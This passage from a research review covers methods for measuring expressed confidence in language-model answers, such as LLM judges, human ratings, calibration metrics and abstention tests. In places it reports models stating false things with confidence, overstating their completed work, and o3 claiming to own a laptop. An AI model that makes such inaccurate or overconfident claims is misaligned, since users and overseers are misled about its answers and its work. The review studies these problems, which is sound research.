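Reusing these prompts can produce misleading scores for refusals. Tao and colleagues told their human raters to give 0 to sentences like "I'm sorry, but I can't definitively answer that." Under the decisiveness prompt, a refusal scores 1.0. This is only a placeholder, since Yona and colleagues leave refusals out of their averages, but a researcher who averaged all the scores would count "I don't know" as perfectly decisive. The 11 refusals in Tao and colleagues' test set would contribute about 68 of the 278 points of mean squared error if the judge gave them the placeholder and people rated them near 0 (11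 errors of 100 points, each squared, then added up and divided by 1,622).

Some judges compare two answers instead of scoring one. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, present a toolkit that shows a judge two answers to the same prompt and asks which one displays a trait more. One of the 40 traits is "makes more confident statements". The judge can also choose both answers or neither. The resulting score, which they call strength, simplifies to:

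strength = (times the tested model wins − times the other model wins) / all comparisons

If the tested model wins 300 of 500 comparisons and loses 80, its strength is (300 − 80) / 500 = 0.44. A strength of 0 means the judge found no overall difference. Choosing between two answers is easier than rating one on a scale, but the result depends on the model chosen for comparison, so the strength can be 0 even if both models are badly overconfident.

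Findeis and colleagues compared ten models with GPT-4o on 500 prompts from real users. They ran the comparison once with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and once with Claude Haiku 4.5. These are some of the results for "makes more confident statements":

| Tested model | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | +0.13 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.12 | +0.44 |
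| GPT-5.3-Chat | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.57 | +0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.41 | +0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.20 | +0.29 |

The judges read the same answers, but their scores had opposite signs for both GPT-5-Chat and GPT-5.1-Chat. A researcher using only the Gemini judge would report that OpenAI's chat models became less confident between these two versions, while one using only the Claude judge would report a large increase.

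Most traits were less sensitive to the choice of judge. Among the GPT models, only "uses more casual language" had a larger gap than GPT-5.1-Chat's 0.56 for confidence. The Gemini judge may have scored Gemini 2.5 Pro high because judges favor models from their own family. Findeis and colleagues treat this only as a possible cause, since the two judges may interpret the trait differently.

Length may explain part of that difference. Both judges found GPT-5.1-Chat far less verbose than GPT-4o, each with a strength of −0.85. Across the published scores for all ten models, the Gemini judge tended to find wordier models more confident (a correlation of about 0.92 between verbosity and confidence), while the Claude judge, if anything, did the opposite (−0.33). Ten models are too few to prove that length caused this, and verbose models may differ in other ways. But anyone who used only the Gemini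 judge could easily mistake a change in length for a change in confidence.

### Human raters

How confident a text sounds depends on its readers, so human ratings are the standard for judging the other instruments. These ratings are expensive and noisier than one might expect of a standard.

Two Feedback Forensics authors rated 101 pairs of chatbot answers for several traits, without seeing the judges' decisions. When both thought one answer was more confident than the other, they picked the same answer only 67% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. They agreed 79% of the time on whether there was a relevant difference, but the kappa was just 0.10, because both favored the same verdict and would often have agreed by chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched their combined choice 84% of the time, but this isn't directly comparable to the 67%, because the combined choice left out the pairs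 on which the two raters had picked opposite answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues' raters may have agreed more because their texts ranged more widely, from scientific findings to heated newspaper comments. They were also rating a slightly different quality, assertiveness, which their instructions defined as how strongly and confidently a text presents its arguments. A rater could therefore reasonably give forceful rhetoric a high score. Tao and colleagues asked raters how confident an answer sounds and told them to ignore whether it was correct, which is closer to measuring expressed confidence in factual answers.

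Researchers can also make agreement look better than it is by choosing raters or discarding ratings. Rathi and colleagues first rated 15 model outputs themselves, then kept the candidate raters whose ratings were closest to their own. This filters out careless raters, but it may also filter out careful ones who interpret the phrases differently. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings and kept 12,762. They discarded ratings far from the average for the sentence's intended confidence level, then dropped sentences with fewer than three ratings left. This left 1,622 of the 10,000 sentences, only 64 of them from the high-confidence level.

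Some of the discarded ratings were surely mistakes, like a score of 100 for a refusal, but others may have been honest disagreement. Tao and colleagues say that both 30% and 70% would be reasonable for "I believe the answer is apple," and an average of 50% would match neither rating. It is therefore better to publish the individual ratings and their spread, and to remove raters only for failing checks that have a clear answer.

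### Where plain statements go

The instruments differ most on the kind of answer that default prompts produce most often:

| Instrument | Treatment of a plain statement |
|---|---|
| Word list of Zhou and colleagues | A separate category, neither hedge nor booster |
| Classifier of Ghafouri and colleagues | A point on the 0–10 scale, learned from whole passages |
| Classifiers of Rathi and colleagues | No category |
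| Model-written training labels of Tao and colleagues | High confidence, coded as 1 |
| Human raters of Tao and colleagues | 70–85 out of 100 in a published example |
| Decisiveness judge of Yona and colleagues | Decisive, at or near 1 |
| Comparisons of Findeis and colleagues | No fixed score; depends on the other answer |

The scale of Sadi and colleagues, which puts plain statements in the middle together with "likely", would add yet another treatment.

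These choices can make the same answers look cautious or confident. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are plain statements, 15 contain a hedge and 5 contain a booster. A researcher who subtracts boosters from hedges gets 10 and might call the model cautious. If the researcher leaves out the plain statements instead, a quarter of the remaining answers sound strongly confident. A three-level scale that gives hedges 0, plain statements 0.5 and boosters 1 produces an average of 0.45. A judge that gives them 0.5, 0.95 and 1 produces an average of about 0.89.

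Readers' ratings again support a high score for plain statements, though perhaps not the maximum. In Tao and colleagues' published examples, the five ratings of "The first meeting between Luce and Graham happened in South Carolina" average 78, while a sentence that begins with "I'm positive" averages 90. These are only two sentences, on different subjects, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap is.

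A study should therefore report the share of plain statements separately from any average. To compute an average, it should score plain statements using readers' ratings of its own texts, because "It's Nouakchott" and an unhedged paragraph of medical advice may not sound equally sure. It should also repeat the analysis with a different score for plain statements to check whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

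Long answers are also hard to judge with a single tone score, which can't separate confidence in an answer from confidence that no answer is available. "There is no way to verify this claim" is a firm statement, but it expresses doubt about the claim. Ghafouri and colleagues dealt with this by having GPT-4 label whether an explanation asserted that a claim was true, asserted that it was false or did neither. Its labels matched a human's 87% of the time on 100 examples. Yona and colleagues' method of scoring each assertion has a similar benefit.

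### Competence claims need their own classifier

A certainty score doesn't measure whether an answer contains a competence claim. "I think I fixed the bug" makes a competence claim but hedges it, while "The bug is in line 40" sounds sure but makes no claim about the model. If one score covered both, it could rise either because the model hedged less or because it took credit for more work, and a researcher couldn't tell which had happened.

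Research on bragging offers a starting point. Jin, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Identification and Classification of Bragging in Social Media*, define bragging as a statement that openly or indirectly gives the speaker credit for something that the speaker and the audience value. They labeled 6,696 English tweets and sorted the bragging into six types: achievements, actions, feelings, traits, possessions and affiliations. Agreement across the seven categories, including "not bragging", was high. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.84. The researchers did the labeling themselves, after discussing their disagreements in practice rounds.

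Three of the types apply fairly well to language models. Achievements and actions cover claims about completed work, and traits, which in this scheme include skills, cover claims about ability. Possessions and affiliations matter less for a chatbot, though o3's claim to own a MacBook Pro would count as a possession. No type covers knowledge, so a classifier for model output would need one for statements such as "I'm familiar with the current tax rules".

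The best classifier that Jin and colleagues trained to separate bragging from other tweets reached a macro-F1 score of 72. This measure combines false alarms and missed cases, and gives both categories equal weight. A program that always answered "not bragging" would score 48. Telling types of bragging apart was much harder, with a best score of 36. The classifier recognized about half of the achievements and traits but only 31% of the actions, so it may miss many claims about actions, such as "I ran the tests."

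Some of its errors would probably recur with chatbot text. It mistook positive sentiment for bragging and missed indirect boasts, such as "9 hr drives feel like nothing now lol". It also made errors on ordinary words like "just", which appear both in boasts and in tweets like "just cleaned my cats' toilets".

The cat example also shows why bragging is, strictly speaking, the wrong target. Jin and colleagues correctly label it as not bragging, since the writer isn't claiming credit for anything impressive. But if a model writes "I just cleaned the data", that is a competence claim, and whether it is true matters a great deal. Most reports of completed work are probably routine statements like this, which a bragging detector would be right to ignore.

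The new classifier should therefore detect any statement in which the model describes what it can do, what it knows or what it has done. It should record the type of claim and score its certainty separately. In the tweets, a personal pronoun followed by a past-tense verb, as in "I finished", was weakly associated with bragging, but it may be a better sign of claims about completed work. The classifier should also record denials such as "I can't access the internet", because a model can understate its abilities as well as overstate them.

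Jin and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers only on tweets, so their scores and high agreement don't show that the method works on model output. Tweets are short and personal, while a coding assistant's report may contain twenty claims about its work in one message. A tweet classifier would need new labels from such reports, with each claim marked separately. Even a perfect classifier would only find the claims and couldn't show whether they are true.

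### Checking an instrument before using it

A study of default tone needs to test its scoring method on its own answers, since accuracy on one kind of text is weak evidence of accuracy on another. The researcher should start with a random sample of answers from every condition, then add enough refusals, partly hedged answers and answers with boosters to test these rare cases. At least three people should rate each answer. An agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points with 100 answers and about 4 with 400. The researcher should not use any of these answers to write the judge's prompt or train the classifier.

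The raters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or which condition it came from. A rater who knows an answer came from the "cautious" prompt may rate it as more cautious for that reason. The researchers should remove model names and system prompts and shuffle the answers. Raters from outside the project are preferable, because the researchers may recognize a model's formatting and know what result they hope for.

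The next step is to compare the instrument with the raters within each condition as well as overall. A wide mix of texts can make an instrument look better than it would on one kind of text, as Ghafouri and colleagues' figures of 0.59 overall and 0.40 for the original explanations show. Agreement between raters is a sensible benchmark. If two people agree on 70% of comparisons, a judge that agrees with one of them on 68% does about as well as another person would.

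A score for expressed confidence also shouldn't depend on whether the answer is right. A simple test is to change the fact and keep the wording. As answers to "What is the capital of Mauritania?", "It's Nouakchott" (correct) and "It's Nouadhibou" (wrong) should get the same score. If the judge scores the correct answer higher, the model will look better calibrated than it is. Telling the judge to ignore outside knowledge doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Feedback Forensics*, the answers the judge rated more confident also tended to be the ones it rated more factually correct. The link may be real, but Findeis and colleagues warn that the judge's biases may exaggerate it.

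Length needs more care, because longer answers may sound more confident to people too. To check whether length affects the judge more than it affects readers, a researcher can take answers that people rated equally confident and see whether the judge scores the longer ones higher. Another test is to add a few neutral sentences to an answer, then have both people and the judge score the two versions. If only the judge's score rises, the judge is partly measuring length.

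A second judge from a different developer should score all the answers, and the study should report both sets of results. Findeis and colleagues recommend a second judge whenever a finding depends on a difference between model families on a single trait. If the two judges disagree about the direction of a difference, blind human ratings of the disputed answers should decide, because averaging the judges' scores would hide the disagreement. If the human raters can't agree either, the study has not found a difference in how confident the models sound.

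## Deciding when expressed confidence is too high

A certainty score is evidence of exaggeration only when a researcher compares it with the correctness of the answers or with the model's internal confidence. Suppose a judge gives a model's answers an average certainty score of 0.87. That score is about right if 87% of the answers are correct and far too high if half of them are wrong. Researchers can make each comparison in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions about the same answers.

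An invented example makes the differences easier to see. A model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right:

| Wording | Answers | Right | Wrong | Certainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Plain | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0.9 or 0.7 |
| Boosted | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.97 |

Plain statements have two possible scores here because scoring instruments disagree about how sure they sound.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

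The simplest measure is a subtraction, which Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, borrow from psychology:

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

A negative result means underconfidence. If plain statements count as 0.9, the mean confidence in the example is (10 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.97) / 100 = 0.867. Accuracy is 0.70, so the model is overconfident by 16.7 percentage points. If plain statements count as 0.7, the mean is 0.707 and the model is overconfident by only 0.7 points.

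So whether the model is judged overconfident depends on the score given to plain statements, even though its answers are the same in both cases. Each change of 0.1 in that score moves the result by 8 points, because 80 of the 100 answers are plain. Readers in the studies described earlier rated plain statements at roughly 78 to 86 out of 100, which would put the overconfidence between about 7 and 14 points.

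A difference between two averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting the answers into groups with similar confidence and comparing confidence with accuracy in each group:

ECE = sum over all groups of (group's share of answers) × |group's accuracy − group's mean confidence|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts. Researchers often sort answers into ten groups by confidence, with one group for answers between 0.8 and 0.9, for example. Here, the three kinds of wording can serve as the groups. If plain statements are assigned a confidence of 0.9, the ECE is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.37 = 0.167. If they are assigned 0.7, it is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.37 = 0.087.

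The ECE falls only by about half, while the overconfidence almost disappears. At 0.7, the plain statements sound slightly too unsure, since 75% of them are right. In the simple subtraction, this offsets the boosted answers, which sound far too sure. ECE doesn't show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough, so Michael and colleagues report both measures.

ECE also depends on how answers are grouped. If a researcher scores plain statements at 0.7 and groups them with the boosted answers, the group's mean confidence is 0.730 and its accuracy is 0.733. The ECE drops to 0.013, and the model looks almost perfectly calibrated.

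The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model expresses a confidence of c. The expected score is then 0.7 × (1 − c)² + 0.3 × c², which is lowest when c is exactly 0.7. A model therefore can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

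The example model has a Brier score of 0.231 if plain statements count as 0.9, and 0.215 if they count as 0.7. It would have done better by attaching "70%" to every answer, which gives 0.210. The four wrong answers with boosters raise the score considerably because squaring gives large errors heavy weight.

The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a knowledgeable model can score well despite some overconfidence. Even so, when *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 frontier models, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline. These scores measure elicited confidence.

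### Counting errors by wording

Some measures work without a numerical score for plain statements. One is the error rate among boosted answers:

error rate among boosted answers = wrong boosted answers / all boosted answers

In the example, this is 4 / 10, or 40%. The error rate is 25% for plain answers and 60% for hedged ones. The hedges are useful warnings, but a reader would be wrong to trust "definitely" more than a plain statement.

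However, ten boosted answers are too few to be sure of that. With 4 errors in 10, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. Small samples are a serious problem for studies of default tone, because models rarely use boosters unprompted. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected had assertive wording.

A phrase's error rate may also not carry over to other kinds of questions. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to express their confidence in words and calculated how often answers with each phrase were right. When they used these figures to predict accuracy on new questions, the average calibration error was about 8 percentage points within the same dataset and about 18 on other datasets. If answers marked "fairly certain" are right 85% of the time on trivia, they may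 be right far more or less often on legal questions.

Another measure starts from the errors:

share of errors without a hedge = wrong answers without a hedge / all wrong answers

The share of wrong answers that have no hedge is informative only next to the same share for right answers. In the example, 24 of the 30 wrong answers (80%) have no hedge, compared with 66 of the 70 right answers (94%). A model that hedged one answer in ten at random would leave about 90% of its wrong answers unhedged, and a model that hedged everything would leave 0% unhedged.

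In Sadi and colleagues' data, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, compared with 88.9% of right answers. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but the error rate for unhedged answers was still high enough that the absence of a hedge gave little reason to trust an answer.

Yona, Geva and Matias propose building this measure into the definition of a hallucination, so that the word covers only confident errors, meaning false information given without appropriate qualification. If any hedge counted as appropriate, the example model would have 24 hallucinations instead of 30, and a developer could remove them all by adding "I think" to every answer. To prevent this, they require hedges to match the model's internal confidence in each answer.

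### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A model's wording helps a reader choose which answers to check if right answers tend to sound surer than wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It has a simple interpretation:

AUROC = chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, counting ties as half

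An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer sounds surer than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The example has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer sounds surer in 516 of them, the wrong answer sounds surer in 336, and 1,248 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (516 + 624) / 2,100, or about 0.54. Most pairs are ties because most answers, right or wrong, are plain statements.

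AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so changing the score of plain statements from 0.9 to 0.7 has no effect on it. This makes AUROC robust but unable to detect overconfidence. A model that scored 0.97 on every right answer and 0.96 on every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC, even though readers would believe its errors.

Sadi and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.56 for the unprompted wording of the models they tested. Measures of internal confidence usually do better. Yona, Geva and Matias reviewed published results for factual questions, and most fell between 0.70 and 0.85. The studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models' wording leaves out information that could help readers.

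Even an AUROC of 0.85 is far from perfect. Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and withholds those with the lowest confidence until only 5% of the rest are wrong. With an AUROC of 0.71, it also has to withhold 52% of its right answers. With 0.85, it still withholds about 28% of them. This loss of right answers is their main argument for hedging doubtful answers instead of withholding them. It also means researchers can't reasonably expect hedges to mark every wrong answer and no right ones.

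### Comparing wording with internal confidence

Faithfulness compares a model's expressed confidence with its internal confidence instead of with the correctness of its answers. Researchers estimate internal confidence from the model's probabilities, from repeated answers, or from both, and the choice of formula affects the result.

**Token probabilities** are the probabilities that a model assigns to the next piece of text. For a multiple-choice question, researchers look at the probabilities of the option letters and ignore everything else:

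internal confidence = probability of the chosen option / total probability of all options

If a model assigns 0.30 to A, 0.10 to B, 0.06 to C and 0.04 to D, its internal confidence in A is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. This method works less well for free text because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Terranova and colleagues instead averaged the probabilities of all the words in the answer, but concluded that the result reflected the fluency of the text more than confidence in the answer.

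Raw token probabilities can also be much too high. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had to divide GPT-4o's raw scores for the options by 4.1 to bring its probabilities into line with its accuracy. With two options, this correction turns a probability of 99% into about 75%. A firmly worded answer that looks faithful to the raw probability could therefore look overconfident once the probability is corrected.

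**Semantic entropy** measures how much the meaning of the answer varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers, grouped those with the same meaning and estimated the probability of each group. They then used this formula:

semantic entropy ≈ −(sum of the logarithms of the groups' probabilities) / (number of groups)

If all the answers mean the same thing and their group has a probability of 1, the entropy is 0. Two groups with a probability of 0.5 each give 0.69. Higher values mean less confidence, but they aren't percentages, so they can't show by how many percentage points an answer's expressed confidence is too high. This version of the formula is also very sensitive to rare answers. Groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.20, which wrongly suggests that the model is less sure than in an even split.

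**Agreement across samples** is the easiest to interpret:

internal confidence = 1 − (sampled answers that contradict the original / all sampled answers)

Yona, Aharoni and Geva had a language model decide which answers contradicted each other. On 100 examples, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels. Their measure of faithfulness compares this internal confidence with decisiveness, the probability that a reader would assign to a claim based on its wording:

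faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence| over all claims in the answer

Suppose "It's Nouakchott" has a decisiveness of 0.95 and 8 of 20 further answers name another city. The internal confidence is 0.60, so the faithfulness is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. A hesitant answer with a decisiveness of 0.25 would also get 0.65. A study of overconfidence should therefore also report decisiveness minus internal confidence, which is +0.35 for the first answer and −0.35 for the second.

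Averaging faithfulness over many answers can make a model look faithful even if it never adjusts its wording. If a model always sounds completely sure, its average faithfulness equals its average internal confidence, which is high if it rarely changes its answers. Yona, Aharoni and Geva correct for this by sorting answers into ten groups by internal confidence and giving each group equal weight. Their metric, conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), is 0.5 for a model that always sounds completely sure.

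The five models that Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 when the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, and none of them hedged. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports similar scores, close to 0.5 or lower, and an average decisiveness near 1.0.

An improvement in cMFG is harder to interpret, because it may mean only that a model hedges more. A model that sounded exactly 50% sure of every answer would score 0.75, although its wording would be unrelated to its internal confidence. The best result in Yona, Aharoni and Geva's tests was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra with an instruction to hedge when uncertain. To show that a model hedges the answers it is less sure of, researchers also need the correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence, which was weak even in the best cases.

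### What models convey when asked

In three 2026 studies, Zhang and colleagues, Liu and Cohan, and Terranova and colleagues compared models' internal confidence with the confidence they express. All three teams asked the models for scores or hedges, so their results are about elicited confidence, not default tone.

Zhang and colleagues tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on ten tasks. On the eight classification tasks, they checked whether stated and internal confidence rose and fell together, whether the two were close in size, and whether stated confidence matched accuracy. These three checks often gave different results. For example, post-trained models had a slightly higher correlation between stated and internal confidence than base models, but their stated confidence was worse calibrated (an expected calibration error of 0.287 against 0.191). *Large Language Models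 Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also found that post-training harms calibration.

Averages can make the link between stated and internal confidence look stronger than it is for individual answers. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores for each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.135 for individual answers. The lower figure is more relevant to a reader deciding whether to trust a single answer.

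Stated and internal confidence can also agree for a bad reason. In a task called Ruin Names, models had to pick humorous edits of well-known names. They did rather badly, but their stated and internal confidence were closely linked. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both may have depended on how familiar a name looked, even when the model chose the wrong option.

Poorly calibrated confidence can still be useful for ranking answers. In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised this to 78.3%.

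Liu and Cohan asked whether a model at least uses its own phrases consistently. If "perhaps" always went with an internal confidence of 80%, a regular user could learn what it meant, even though most people would take it to mean less. For each phrase in each of 11 datasets, they calculated:

marker internal confidence = average internal confidence of the sentences that contain the phrase

They then used these averages to predict the internal confidence of new sentences. For GPT-5, the average error was 11 percentage points on questions from the same dataset and 26 points on other datasets. The error was larger on other datasets for all 13 models, though for Gemini 3.1 Pro it rose only from 8 to 12 points. A user who had learned how GPT-5 expresses confidence on history questions could badly misjudge how confident it is in its answers about medicine.

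Terranova and colleagues tested 23 versions of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions in each of seven languages. They scored each hedge using the range of probabilities that native speakers had given to similar phrases, instead of a single number. If native speakers place a phrase anywhere between 40% and 60%, an answer with that phrase counts partly towards each confidence group in that range. This makes the result depend less on an arbitrary value for "probably".

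The best measure of confidence depended on the type of question. Token probabilities did best on multiple-choice questions, followed by agreement across samples. In a smaller test without answer options, hedges did better than token probabilities (an ECE of 0.49 versus 0.54), but both were poor. Most ordinary questions have no answer options, so the multiple-choice ranking may not apply to them.

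Terranova and colleagues also found underconfidence. Some models expressed less than 25% confidence in their answer to a four-option question, although a random guess would be right 25% of the time. Calibration was better in English than in most of the other languages, so English-only tests could overstate how well a model conveys its confidence.

The two studies had different results on whether asking a model to express confidence changes the internal confidence researchers want to measure. When Zhang and colleagues removed the request for a score, accuracy stayed the same and token probabilities changed little. When Terranova and colleagues showed models five examples and had them answer with a hedge, the ECE of the token probabilities rose from 0.11 to 0.28. Asking for a number alongside an answer may interfere less than asking the model to reword the answer. Either way, researchers should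 measure internal confidence with the same prompt that produced the answer they are judging.

### Do models act on their confidence?

Faithfulness makes more sense as a standard if internal confidence affects what models do. Kumaran and colleagues looked for such an effect in decisions about whether to answer. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, and it got 63.7% right. When they added an option to abstain, GPT-4o chose it for 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose to 69.1%. Its internal confidence in the first round predicted abstention much better than the difficulty or subject of the question did.

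To test whether confidence caused the abstentions, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They computed the difference between its activations in high-confidence and low-confidence cases, then added that difference while the model processed new questions. Abstentions fell from 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence one. This is good evidence that the activations affect abstention, but "high confidence" here meant a large gap between the best answer and the option to abstain. The intervention may therefore have partly changed the model's tendency to abstain directly.

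RiskEval, a test by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, points the other way. Models get 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. If c is the model's confidence and λ the penalty, the expected score for answering is c − (1 − c) × λ. Answering is worthwhile only if

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

A model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident when the penalty for a wrong answer is 10 points, and at least 99% confident when the penalty is 100.

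The ten models in the test almost never abstained, however large the penalty. GPT-5 mini's stated confidence averaged 67% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. With penalties of 10 or more, it followed the rule for its own stated confidence only 26% of the time. Its average score, rescaled for the size of the penalty, was −0.54, but rose to −0.09 when the researchers made its decisions by applying the rule to its stated confidence. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

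These results can be reconciled, because a model can choose the right questions to skip and still skip far too few. Kumaran and colleagues mainly showed that models abstain on the questions where their confidence is lowest. RiskEval tests whether models abstain often enough when errors are penalized more heavily.

The prompts also differed. Kumaran and colleagues warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer, which wasn't true, and told them that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In a later test, they stated the required confidence as a percentage, so the models didn't have to work it out from a penalty. GPT-4o abstained more often as the required percentage rose, and was too cautious. But Gemma rarely abstained until the researchers had tried 20 rewordings of the prompt. They dropped a Llama model from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

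So models have internal signals of doubt, but whether these affect their behavior depends heavily on the prompt. Neither study examined the wording of ordinary answers, but their results suggest that a firmly worded answer is weak evidence that the model had no internal sign of doubt, because models also answer when their own stated confidence is too low to justify answering.

### Hard questions and easy questions

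The same model can look overconfident or underconfident depending on the questions it is asked. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, to state how likely their answers were to be correct. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On easier science and reading questions, nearly all of them were underconfident.

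Psychologists have long called this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. As questions get harder, confidence usually changes less than accuracy. If accuracy falls from 95% to 60% while confidence falls only from 90% to 80%, 5 points of underconfidence become 20 points of overconfidence.

The law school and science questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that uses only one type of question. A model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses their age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. American life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the researchers don't need to estimate accuracy from a sample of right and wrong answers.

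| Required precision | Average stated confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models adjusted their confidence, but not enough. Their stated confidence had an average correlation with the true probability of 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six.

In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was also larger on hard tasks than on standard ones for all 12 models tested. The Claude model went from 2.5 points underconfident on standard tasks to 19.6 points overconfident on hard ones. In RiskEval, Gemini 3 Flash had an ECE of 0.51 on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.06 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its average stated confidence was high on both, at 89% and 94%.

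Studies of default tone are probably even more vulnerable to this effect, because most default answers are plain statements. If a plain statement counts as 0.9 confidence and a model answers nearly everything that way, its expressed confidence hardly changes with difficulty. It will seem underconfident by 5 points on questions it gets right 95% of the time and overconfident by 30 points on questions it gets right 60% of the time, so the result mostly measures how hard the questions are.

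This also complicates comparisons over time. Once models do well on a benchmark, researchers tend to replace it with a harder one. A new model may therefore look as overconfident on the latest benchmark as an old model did on an earlier one, even if the new model is right about nearly everything that ordinary users ask.

A study should report expressed confidence and accuracy separately for easy, medium and hard questions. Researchers can sort the questions by another model's results, because sorting them by the tested model's own errors would exaggerate the effect of difficulty. To estimate how often ordinary users receive answers that sound too sure, researchers also need a sample of the questions those users ask.

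## Unprompted confidence in answers to factual questions

When the prompt doesn't mention certainty, language models answer most factual questions with a plain statement, whether the answer is right or wrong. They seldom use hedges, and they use boosters even less often. The best evidence comes from commercial models from 2023 and open models from 2026. For the newest commercial models, researchers have mostly measured the confidence a model states on request or its willingness to decline a question, neither of which shows how confident its ordinary answers sound.

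### Exam questions in 2023

Between June and November 2023, Zhou and colleagues asked nine models 284 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. The models were three from OpenAI's GPT family, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and three versions of Anthropic's Claude. One prompt contained little more than the question and its options. Another 48 prompts added an instruction to explain the reasoning step by step, express certainty, or do both.

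| Instruction added to the question | Prompts | Answers with a marker of certainty or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% |
| Explain the reasoning | 8 | 16% |
| Express certainty, with or without reasoning | 40 | 65% |

The 5% and 16% figures are unprompted, because those prompts didn't mention certainty, while the 65% figure is elicited. The 16% is probably closer to what a chatbot user would have seen, because a model explaining its reasoning writes several sentences instead of a single letter, and any of them could contain a word like "probably". Even so, 84% of those explanations contained no marker from the word list.

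Asking for reasoning doesn't always make markers more common. They appeared in 71% of answers when the prompt asked only for certainty, and in 57% when it also asked for reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues also found that models used boosters in 20% of answers and hedges in 14%, and that 47% of the answers with boosters were wrong. These figures come almost entirely from the 48 longer prompts, 40 of which asked for certainty, so they do not describe default tone. They show that models from 2023 often chose bold wording when they had to say how sure they were. Six of the nine models clearly favored boosters, Claude 2 was more balanced, and two smaller models, Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant, used more hedges than boosters.

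Answers with boosters were wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for answers with hedges. Answers with boosters made up 17% of all wrong answers, which implies that roughly 55% of all answers were wrong. Answers with boosters were therefore slightly more accurate than average, on questions that were hard for these models.

### Open models in 2026

Sadi and colleagues made the most direct recent measurement of unprompted hedging. In May 2026, they tested five open-weight models: Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B from Google, gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B from Alibaba and Nemotron 3 Super from Nvidia. The 142 questions covered trivia, geography, clinical knowledge, popular misconceptions and a little law. Each model received every question in two forms, one complete and one that left out what the question was about.

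Two of the researchers labeled each answer as right, wrong or an abstention (including requests for the missing information). They also labeled the wording as hedged, qualified (including plain statements) or assertive. Before scoring, they had registered their hypotheses, including the prediction that a model would still sound confident when wrong.

The models answered 98.3% of the complete questions. When the key information was missing, they asked for it or declined 33.7% of the time and guessed the rest of the time. These are the results for the questions they did answer:

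| Form of the question | Error rate | Wrong answers with a hedge | Right answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 39.1% | 22.3% | 8.2% |
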